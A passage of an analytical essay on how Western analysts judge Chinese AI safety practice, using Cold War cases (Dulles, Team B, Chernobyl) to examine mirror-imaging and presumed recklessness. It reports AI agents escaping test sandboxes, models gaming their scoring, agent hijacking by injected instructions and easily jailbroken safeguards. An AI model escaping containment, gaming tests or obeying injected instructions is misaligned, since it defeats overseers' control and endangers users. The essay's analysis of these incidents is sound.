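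An analyst who expected to find a Chinese copy of the British institute could easily conclude from its absence that China doesn't care about AI safety, because she assumes that a government that took the danger seriously would do what hers did. Mirror-imaging leads to a harsh judgment here, although people usually associate it with generous ones.

How strongly the absence of a central testing institute suggests that the Chinese government is careless depends largely on the analyst's assumption about how a careful Chinese government would organise the work. Suppose, using invented figures, she thinks a careful government would set up a central institute 80% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. Finding none is then 4.5 times as likely if the government is careless (90% against 20%), which is fairly strong evidence. But if a careful Chinese government would usually divide the work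 among existing bodies, and would set up a central institute only 20% of the time, finding none is only 1.125 times as likely if the government is careless (90% against 80%), which is almost no evidence.

She would do better to ask whether anyone in China does what the institutes do. Triolo's account suggests that some of this work is not being done. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops advanced models while also evaluating other people's. He found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. Such gaps are better evidence about Chinese safety practice than the lack of a body with the same name.

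The same search could be repeated for independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic, the American laboratory, has called for. The Standard notes that China has not proposed such monitors and relies on developers' obligations, state standards, security assessments and outside testing. The lack of monitors doesn't show that China has less oversight, because that depends on how strictly officials apply these measures.

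### Is China racing to AGI?

Many Americans assume that China is racing the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". For Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a journalist searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing.

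The idea is older than the commission's report. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* relays a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The companies' claims are weak evidence for the story because they have an interest in it, though it could still be true.

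Most of the published evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not prioritising AGI. AI+, its most comprehensive plan for AI, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. A reporter for Transformer also found no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably need. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the country's top leaders had not made AGI a national target.

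Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A plan for putting AI into factories and hospitals would probably leave out AGI whether or not another part of the government was pursuing it. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI, but a company may be just as ambitious and raise less because investors offer less. The sources also overlap. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's reporter wrote a paper together, and Loke also contributed to the Graylin report, so an analyst should not count them as three independent judgments.

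Secrecy is a better reason for doubt. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk points out that China built its first nuclear weapons and satellite in secret, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of how much computing power China has for AI. She put the chance that the state keeps China's most powerful model for itself at 45%, while three colleagues gave estimates between 10% and 20%. Observers who look for one giant, visible programme may also be assuming that other countries race as America does.

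The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, is working on models that handle images and sound as well as text because it considers this a step towards AGI. The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but that the government, as far as outsiders can see, is not running a crash programme to do so.

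Chinese developers may also mean something different by "AGI". People at the Chinese laboratories that Graylin visited or heard about defined it as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. The American commission wanted a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Some Chinese scientists, including Yao, think that real AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. But OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work, so the difference is not purely national.

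Translation adds to the confusion. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful technology like electricity more than a new kind of mind. Transformer cites a line in China's latest Five-Year Plan about exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence". Yet Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. They can both be right if the phrase in the plan doesn't mean what Americans mean by AGI.

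An analyst who believes Chinese developers are racing to build superhuman AI may draw either of two opposite conclusions about their safety practice. She may expect them to cut corners because they are in a hurry, or to share American researchers' fears because they are building the same thing. If they aren't racing, neither conclusion follows, but their systems may still be unsafe. A company that expects to build AI that does office work well will worry about mistakes and complaints. It may not prepare for a system that its staff can't stop, even if the system it builds turns out to need that preparation.

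### Will a Party that prizes control insist on controllable AI?

One argument for optimism about Chinese safety practice relies on the Communist Party's character instead of on its documents. Zhang makes part of it when she writes that a "let it rip" approach to powerful models goes against the deep conservatism of Chinese policymaking. In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The Party prizes control over China's society, economy and technology.
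2. Its leaders understand that an AI system pursuing aims of its own would threaten that control.
3. They will therefore insist that Chinese AI remain controllable, even when this slows development.
4. Chinese laboratories will do what the leaders insist on.

It would follow that Chinese laboratories will work hard to keep their systems aligned.

The Party prizes control, but that is weak evidence that its leaders see misaligned AI as a threat to it, because the Party has most experience with controlling content. A regulator can check content by asking a model thousands of questions and reading the answers. A company can pass by training the model to refuse certain subjects, or by putting a filter between the model and the user. Neither step shows what the model will do when it works alone for hours on a task. A model that never mentions a forbidden subject might still cheat on its tests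 or attack a computer it was told to leave alone. Xi also uses "control" to mean independence from foreign technology, which has even less to do with a model's aims. Training a model on Chinese chips makes it more "controllable" in that sense but doesn't make it better aligned.

Developers use similar methods for both kinds of control, training a model to avoid forbidden subjects and training it to follow instructions. Chinese officials also already assess models before release, and could add tests for dangerous behaviour to their procedures. The framework of September 2026 and Wang's warning suggest that at least some of them now recognise the threat, so this premise is stronger than it was when CAICT published its ranking.

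It is harder to say whether the leaders would accept slower development. The framework's opening principles list innovation as the first priority and, in the same sentence, make preventing risk the starting point of policy. Xi told the conference that he wanted the "fine steed" of AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". He may have to choose between the two, and nothing he has said in public shows which he would give up. According to Loke, after the 2023 rules the State Council told regulators to respond to new risks with narrow prohibitions and not to discourage good-faith innovation.

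The leaders' wishes must then reach the laboratories. The framework is voluntary, and Graylin heard that developers see safety mainly as complying with rules, so a wish that never becomes a rule may change little. Another ChinaTalk writer points out that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot both released powerful open-weight models with no sign of close official scrutiny. But companies keep in regular informal contact with regulators, and may have had approval that outsiders could not see. A third writer notes that the people who know enough to brief the government on AI also have a stake in the industry, so they have a reason to play down its dangers.

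Even an obedient laboratory can fail if nobody knows how to do what the leaders want. A regulator can list forbidden subjects and test a model for them, but there is no agreed test for whether a model has the aims its developers intended. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who thinks that superintelligent systems could threaten human existence, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend dangerous AI projects. His proposal suggests that the Party's authority does not already settle the matter.

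A chain of plausible premises can give its conclusion only weak support. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This limits how much an analyst can learn from the Party's love of control. The 41% is not an estimate of how careful Chinese laboratories are, because they might align their systems carefully for other reasons.

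### Hazards that every developer faces

The best reply is that the dangers are technical and affect every developer. A developer can notice that an agent ignored its instructions without holding Western ideas of alignment. Chinese and American companies train their models in similar ways, so they should run into similar problems, such as models that exploit loopholes in their scoring. Such models are also bad products, so companies have a reason to fix them whatever their governments think. On this view, it is as reasonable to assume that Chinese engineers care about alignment as it is to assume that foreign aircraft designers care about metal fatigue.

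Recent events support part of the reply. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. In August, researchers said, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox (an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems) at the UK AI Security Institute. Wang's warning came within weeks of these incidents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how they frame and prioritise them. Concordia AI works to bring the two sides together, so Tse may see more agreement than there is, but CAICT's report fits his description.

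The reply works much better for some hazards than for others. Customers complain when an agent deletes their files, so any company that wants customers has a reason to act. They won't complain about a model that would misbehave only in rare circumstances, or one that misbehaves only inside the company. A laboratory finds these problems only if it looks for them, and looking takes staff and computing power. Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip sales make Chinese laboratories more likely to cut corners on testing. They want the chips, so they had an interest in saying this, but a shortage of computing power would plausibly have that effect.

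People can also see the same hazard and draw different lessons from it. When the heads of several American companies called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called the appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports. An American analyst might have expected the Chinese press to welcome the warnings, because Xi had given a similar warning two months earlier.

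An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that engineers at a leading Chinese laboratory have seen their models cheat on tasks, because almost anyone who trains such models does. But she can't infer that the laboratory has prepared for a model that resists correction. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and began to speak about it more seriously as the models neared the frontier. The hazards themselves could explain this change. But Lu also thinks that China wants to be credible as a global leader on AI, which would lead decision-makers to say the same things. If the hazards are the main reason, Chinese laboratories should also be tightening controls on the models they use internally, where foreigners can't see the changes.

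## Presuming that an adversary is reckless

An analyst who distrusts Beijing is presuming recklessness if she concludes that Chinese laboratories have no tighter controls because foreigners can't see any, but would also dismiss such controls if a laboratory showed them to her. She may be right that there are none. But she would reach the same conclusion either way, because she treats published test results as propaganda and silence as a cover-up.

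Suspicion of a rival can be justified. The Americans who suspected Moscow of lying about its biological weapons were right. Suspicion becomes a bias when no evidence would change the analyst's mind. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a company is careless at 90%, and the company then lets foreign testers examine a model before release. If she thinks a careful company is five times as likely to do this as a careless one, the odds of carelessness fall from 9:1 to 9:5, a probability of about 64%. A colleague who also starts at 90% but gives no weight to any sign of care will stay at 90% whatever precautions the company takes.

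An analyst can reasonably ignore a particular piece of evidence that a rival is careful, since much of what companies and governments publish about safety takes little effort to produce. Asking analysts in advance what they would expect to see from a careful rival but not from a careless one can distinguish those who discount weak evidence from those who presume recklessness. If an analyst cannot name anything, their judgment that the rival is reckless is not based on evidence.

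### John Foster Dulles and Soviet conciliation

The political scientist Ole Holsti looked for this kind of belief in the public record of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) studied how Dulles's general view of the world affected his picture of the Soviet Union. He extracted 3,584 statements about the Soviet Union from 434 documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress, and sent questionnaires to Dulles's close associates.

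Holsti sorted the statements into four groups. Dulles described Soviet policy in 2,246 statements, which Holsti scored from friendly to hostile. Another 732 were about Soviet strength or weakness, 290 were about whether Soviet policy was succeeding or failing, and 316 were general judgments of the Soviet Union as good or bad. Holsti gave each statement a number for its direction and intensity, averaged the numbers over successive periods, and checked which averages rose and fell together.

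Dulles's general opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed in periods when he thought its policy less hostile. If he had been learning from Soviet conduct, his opinion should have improved. Instead, he tended to describe the Soviet Union in those periods as weaker and less successful. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, for example, Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and said that he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

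Political scientists call this pattern the "inherent bad faith" model, a phrase that Holsti took from Henry Kissinger. The observer takes hostile acts as confirmation of the adversary's bad character and friendly acts as signs of weakness or deception.

Holsti's numbers do not show that Dulles was wrong. The Soviet economy had serious problems, which may well have been one reason for the cuts. Dulles also had to keep allies together and persuade Congress to pay for defence, so he had reasons to sound harsher in public than in private. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that he and President Eisenhower revised their view of the Soviet Union only in 1956, after three years of change following Stalin's death. On that account, Dulles's belief did change, but very slowly.

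Psychologists have studied the habit behind the model, in which people explain others' actions by character and their own by circumstances. The evidence for this as a general rule is weaker than textbooks long suggested. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no difference on average between how people explained their own behaviour and other people's. The difference did appear for bad outcomes, where people were more likely to blame circumstances for their own.

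Thomas Pettigrew suggested in 1979 that prejudiced people attribute a disliked group's bad acts to its nature but its good acts to luck, special effort or pressure. In a small 1974 study that he drew on, Hindu office workers in southern India gave Hindus more credit than Muslims for acts of kindness. Later results were mixed. Miles Hewstone and Colleen Ward found the pattern among Malays in Malaysia but not among the Chinese minority. Dulles's statements fit Pettigrew's description closely, since he attributed Soviet hostility to communism and Soviet conciliation to economic trouble.

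### Team B

In the 1970s a group of outside experts tried to correct mirror-imaging in American intelligence and ended up close to Dulles's position. In August 1975 a board of prominent citizens that advised President Ford on intelligence complained that the agencies' annual estimate understated Soviet progress on nuclear weapons, and it wanted outsiders to judge the same secret evidence separately. William Colby, the CIA director, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Two panels examined technical questions, and a third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel.

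The introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organisers deliberately chose people who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The team had at most twelve weeks for its work.

Team B's main charge was mirror-imaging, which it called perhaps the "single gravest cause" of American misunderstanding. The agencies learned a great deal about Soviet weapons from satellites and listening devices, but very little about what Soviet leaders wanted them for. According to Team B, the analysts filled this gap by assuming that the Soviets shared the American view that nuclear war was mutual suicide and nuclear weapons were useful only to deter it. Pipes and his colleagues argued from Soviet military writing, civil defence and the scale of the buildup that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

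US intelligence did underestimate the Soviet missile buildup in the 1960s. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, reviews the record in CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. It had 1,371. Even air force intelligence, usually the most pessimistic agency, had expected no more than 900. The 1965 estimate was also far too low, and it explicitly assumed that Moscow wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent".

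But Team B replaced this assumption with one that Soviet conduct could hardly contradict. In its account, Soviet leaders acted cautiously when the balance of power was against them and boldly when it favoured them, so even their caution was a sign of patience. Team B saw arms control talks as a way for them to compete more effectively with the United States. Someone who accepted this account would have struggled to say what a Soviet government content with deterrence would have done differently.

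The section on submarines shows how Team B handled missing evidence. American missile submarines were hard to find, and the Soviets were spending heavily on ways to detect them without sound. The agencies had seen the research but no working system. Team B found the absence of one "difficult to understand" after so much spending, and suggested that the Soviets could already have deployed some of these systems. But it admitted that nobody could forecast the programme's success with any assurance, and asked for a scientific review.

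The spending was a fair reason to think that a system might exist, but the failure to see one was not. Barring a false alarm, analysts will always see nothing if there is no system, but if there is one, they will see nothing only when they miss it. Seeing nothing can therefore lower the probability that a system exists or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Suppose the spending alone had made a deployed system 50% likely, and American intelligence would have spotted such a system 60% of the time. After it spotted nothing, the probability should have fallen to about 29% (0.5 × 0.4, divided by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5). Only someone already sure that the system existed could treat the lack of sightings as a sign of how well the Soviets had hidden it.

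Team B also mirror-imaged. The agencies disagreed about whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, was meant for targets in Europe and Asia or for the United States. Team B reasoned that the Soviets could refuel it in the air and send it against the United States, because the United States planned to use its own medium-range FB-111 that way against the Soviet Union. It forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, puts the actual number that year at 235, and according to the CIA history the Soviets deployed the bomber for targets closer to home. Garthoff argues that Americans kept missing how much the Soviets cared about Europe and Asia because Americans cared most about weapons that could cross oceans. He calls this a kind of mirror-imaging that the critics of mirror-imaging had not recognised.

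The best check on the larger claims came from Soviet records. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. One dispute in 1976 was about whether new Soviet missiles were accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius within which half the warheads land. The agencies had put this radius at about 470 metres. After the outside experts challenged this figure, estimates generally used about 400. The Soviet records give 650 to 700 metres, so the change moved the estimate further from the truth.

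American intelligence credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy American silos that, by Podvig's calculation, it barely reached ten years later, in 1991. He concludes that Moscow was not planning to win a nuclear war and could not have won one, and that inertia in its arms industry drove most of the buildup. Much of the money went into protecting missiles so they could survive an attack and strike back.

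Team B had treated the protection of command posts as clear evidence that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war. Soviet officers inferred aggression from the opposite evidence. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, they studied photographs of American missile silos, thought the silos had little protection and stood too close together, and concluded that the United States meant to strike first. The inference had some logic, since a missile that cannot survive an attack is most useful to the side that shoots first, but it ignored the American submarines, which could survive.

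### The case for Team B

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the affair in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The committee accepted that outsiders should criticise estimates and that Team B had made some valid points, but it concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. Two senators defended Team B in separate statements. Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had misled, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to judge who was right about the Soviet Union, and argued that nobody can assess an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

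Wallop's standard is the right one, but by now it mostly counts against Team B. The panel was right that the agencies had undercounted missiles for years and had been too quick to assume that Moscow wanted what Washington wanted. Garthoff also confirms that Soviet plans for a war in Europe called for an all-out offensive to the west. But the archives undercut the claim that Soviet leaders were working towards a winnable nuclear war, as do later interviews in which Soviet officials described accepting a deterrent role for nuclear weapons by the late 1960s.

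Pipes defended his panel ten years later in *Team B*. He recalled an American official who said that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment, and noted that by then few people found this remarkable. Pipes meant that American thinking had caught up with Soviet thinking. But the example also weakens his inference from Soviet preparations, because Soviet officials, like American ones, could prepare to prevail in a war that they hoped to deter.

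Moynihan's defence also has a limit. Critics chosen for their disagreement are good at finding flaws in an estimate, but that does not make them the right people to write its replacement, and the panel took on both tasks. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still warns that some of the pitfalls Team B identified, including mirror-imaging, distort American assessments of adversaries. That warning can be correct even though Team B's picture of the Soviet Union was wrong.

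### Who can be trusted with nuclear weapons

Dulles and Team B were judging hostility, which is different from carelessness. A government can threaten its neighbours and still look after its weapons. The Soviet Union, for instance, built an elaborate system to ensure that only its leaders could authorise a launch. An analyst who has shown that a rival is hostile still needs separate evidence about how safely it works.

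Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had done fieldwork among American weapons scientists, argued in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999) that Western officials and journalists often took it for granted that the established nuclear powers could be trusted with the bomb and that poorer countries could not. They said that these countries were too poor to afford nuclear weapons, that their conflicts made deterrence unstable, that they lacked the technical skill to keep the weapons safe, and that their politics were too immature. Gusterson found similar failings among the established powers on all four points. He objected to the double standard, but did not recommend that more countries build the bomb.

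The American safety record gave him plenty of material. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An American weapons engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, documented many American near-accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), but he still thought that new nuclear states would face extra dangers. He argued that armed forces with little civilian supervision may favour attacking early, that engineers in a secret programme cannot test safety openly, and that a poor government may not pay for safety devices. He reported that one United Nations inspector feared an Iraqi bomb design might go off if it fell from a desk. In 2001 he pointed to Kashmir, where Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held territory in 1999, a year after both countries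 tested nuclear weapons. He blamed the decision partly on the army's power within Pakistan's government.

Jordan Seng also compared organisations but disagreed with Sagan, arguing in 1997 that small arsenals are easier to control because they involve fewer people and sites. Accidents since then have not settled the question. In 2007 an American crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. In 2022 India fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan by mistake during maintenance. Both India and the United States keep most of their accidents secret, so outsiders cannot calculate which is safer.

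Sagan's suspicion passes the test that Dulles's failed. He developed his theory on American organisations before applying it abroad, and he named features, such as civilian control and money for safety devices, that an outsider could look for and might find to be adequate. Gusterson's objection still applies to anyone who reaches Sagan's conclusion without checking for such features.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

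Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI laboratories, because engineers on both sides of the Cold War were trying to prevent the same kind of accident. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Soviet commentators blamed private companies for putting profit before safety and said that state ownership protected against this. Some Soviet engineers had doubts. Later that year Nikolai Dollezhal, who had led the design of the reactor type used at Chernobyl, co-wrote an article in the Communist Party's main journal that questioned building so many nuclear plants in the crowded west of the country.

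In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test. Western commentators blamed Soviet secrecy, bad design and a system in which people followed orders and were punished for questioning them. Lord Marshall, who ran the board that generated most of Britain's electricity, wrote that concern for safety was so ingrained in the British nuclear industry that such an accident would not happen there.

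The Western explanation was largely true. The Chernobyl reactor had no containment building of the Western kind, and its power tended to rise when its cooling water boiled. Soviet authorities had also kept its weaknesses from the people who ran it. These differences help explain why Chernobyl was so much worse than Three Mile Island, but they do not show that Western plants had nothing to learn from it.

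The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl shared a cause, which was the industry's failure to pass on information that the operators needed. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania. In the Soviet Union, an accident at Leningrad in 1975 had shown how unstable the Chernobyl type of reactor could be at low power. Tests at another plant in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not know this.

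A Soviet official who asked in 1979 how the lesson of Davis-Besse got lost might then have asked who had heard about Leningrad, but one who blamed capitalism had little reason to. The Americans did some of this self-examination after Chernobyl, when they reviewed one of their own reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that also used graphite and lacked a Western-style containment building. The government shut it down for safety improvements in January 1987 and never restarted it.

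Richard Cook and David Woods, who study how complex systems fail, named this habit in *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006). They examined a chemical fire at a high-technology factory in the United States. The staff there knew about a similar earlier fire at one of the company's plants abroad, but they had focused on how that plant and its workers differed from their own and decided they had little to learn from the fire.

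People can always find a reason to dismiss someone else's accident, because no two accidents are alike in every detail. The differences are usually easy to see, but finding a shared cause requires working out what went wrong in both places. Dismissing the accident also spares an organisation from having to change anything. If the accident was an adversary's, an engineer who says "that could have been us" may also sound as though he is defending the enemy.

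AI developers now have the same choice. An engineer in Beijing can blame American haste for the escape of OpenAI's agents, and an engineer in San Francisco can blame Chinese indifference for Kimi K3's behaviour in the British sandbox. Neither will then have a reason to check whether their own lab's sandbox has the same gap.

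## Does the evidence show that Chinese developers are reckless?

An engineer in San Francisco who blames Chinese indifference for an accident has some evidence for her view. Chinese laboratories publish few safety tests, and their models often help with requests that American models refuse. She may be right about these laboratories even if she made up her mind before looking at the evidence.

Recklessness means knowingly endangering other people, so an analyst who calls a laboratory reckless needs evidence that it knew of a serious danger and skipped precautions it could have taken. Evidence that the laboratory did less than the most careful American company isn't enough, because most American companies did less than that too.

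### The case against the Chinese laboratories

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley made an early version of the case in their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. They argued that an AI disaster was especially likely to begin in China because the Chinese authorities had a history of neglecting technological hazards and then mishandling the resulting crises. They reasoned from China's record in other fields, and had little other evidence because outsiders then had few strong Chinese models to test.

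By 2026 the critics had test results. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper the American laboratory published in May, urges Washington to tighten controls on chip sales and lock in a lead over China of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic accepts that more Chinese researchers now worry about AI risks, but writes that this "has not translated into safety practices on par with labs in the US". It says that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of malicious requests in a US government test, compared with 8% for American models. It adds that Chinese laboratories often release capable models as open weights, which lets anyone remove any safeguards.

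In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) goes further. He calls capable Chinese models "recklessly permissive by default" and writes that their developers have few if any safeguards against biological misuse. He also thinks Western researchers have given these developers "a free pass" by studying American models almost exclusively. Remler mainly worries about what the Communist Party and other hostile actors could do with Chinese models. He largely sets aside the danger that a model might act on its own, since that may not be unique to China. His charge of recklessness is therefore about misuse, and he offers little evidence on loss of control.

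Like Drexel and Kelley, Remler argues from other fields. He cites American suspicions about China's biological weapons programme, and the view of the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA that Covid-19 most likely came from a laboratory incident in Wuhan. The CIA and the Energy Department hold that view with low confidence. Even if the agencies are right, a virology institute's precautions are a poor guide to those of a software company in Hangzhou.

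Anthropic competes with the companies it is judging. It wants chip controls that would slow them down, and it accuses them of copying American models by training on their outputs. These interests don't make its figures wrong, and a government body produced the 94%. But Anthropic chose which figures to print, and it probably left out some that favour its rivals.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to Anthropic about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares its confidence to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions. Several concern timing, such as the assumption that armies could field a new AI capability within weeks. Only one directly concerns safety. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and that a large American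 lead would leave more room for caution.

Ding is not convinced that a large lead produces safer AI. He cites a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which teams racing to build AI can go faster by skimping on safety. In the version where each team knows only its own ability, adding a team makes the outcome more dangerous if ability matters little, but safer if it matters a lot. He adds that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

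Ding does not dispute the count of 13 laboratories or the 94%. Someone could accept all his objections and still think that Chinese laboratories are careless, because most of what he attacks is Anthropic's forecast and its advice to Washington. The charge of recklessness needs four other premises:

1. Chinese laboratories publish little about the safety of their models.
2. Their models refuse fewer dangerous requests than American ones.
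3. Publications and refusals are a fair guide to the rest of a laboratory's safety practice.
4. American laboratories do better on the parts of safety practice that matter most.

### How little they publish

Anthropic's count of three in 13 is "as of last year", so it describes 2025 and leaves out every model released since. According to the same count, none of the 13 had disclosed tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic gives no matching figure for American laboratories, though the leading three clearly publish much more.

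Most of the newer evidence is consistent with the count. By 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French company Mistral had not. The graders gave all four an F for risk assessment because there was so little to assess. Remler writes that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for biological risks.

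There are exceptions. The institute's graders credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and the Future of Life Institute noted in December 2025 that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assesses risk. In August 2026 Z.ai gave scores for its new model GLM-5.3 on two tests of hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also warned that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws to need a delayed release. Hacking is one of the severe risks that American laboratories test for, so a new count should include Z.ai's disclosure.

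Foreigners also miss things that Chinese organisations publish. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding took back his earlier report that CAICT's benchmark had come to focus on hallucination, because he had overlooked CAICT's detailed July 2025 assessments of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. If Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for specialists, can miss these assessments, less practised readers will miss more. Remler describes CAICT's published results as cursory and anonymised, which does not fit the assessments Ding found.

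Chinese developers publish less about safety than American ones, but this does not show that they test less. American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so their openness is partly compliance. Chinese law requires a developer to file documents with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before it offers a model to the public. That gives a company a reason to write things down for officials, but no reason to show them to foreigners. Critics are still right to complain that Chinese developers publish little.

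### What their models refuse

CAISI, the US testing body, published the 94% figure in its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. Its testers gave DeepSeek's and American models the same kind of openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. CAISI separately tested whether an attacker could hijack AI agents with malicious instructions. Agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey, for instance by sending phishing emails or handing over passwords.

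The jailbreak was publicly known, and a developer that had tried well-known tricks on its own model would have found the weakness quickly. Either DeepSeek did not look or it did not think the weakness worth fixing. This is evidence of carelessness about misuse, but it covers only one company and a model from May 2025, and it does not show how the model answers people who ask without a jailbreak.

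Later tests of other models gave similar results. Anthropic cites an independent April 2026 assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse CBRN requests far more often than leading American models did. The safeguards of its successor, Kimi K3, also failed in the British and American tests of July. That month the newsletter AI Under Heaven reported a UK AISI finding that a user could get past DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking simply by asking again.

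Chinese testers, who have no obvious motive to make Chinese models look bad, agree. In late 2025 CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

American safeguards fail too, but breaking them can take much more work. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tried. But the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A safeguard that takes a specialist days to break will stop most people, whereas one that fails when the user repeats the question will stop almost nobody.

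Refusal rates for Chinese models have also swung sharply. Remler reports that on a benchmark of harmful biological questions, refusals fell between an earlier and a later release from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models and from 34% to under 1% for MiniMax's. The drops came when the companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Remler says refusals recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the drop. He infers that Chinese developers patch their models to match published scores rather than building safety in from the start.

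The falls do suggest that nobody at these companies checked refusals before release, or that nobody with authority cared. But Remler also uses the recovery against the companies, even though a responsible company would fix a fault after outsiders pointed it out. He also concludes that Chinese developers "have done nothing to address" biological risks, which contradicts his own statement that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse harmful biological questions at high rates.

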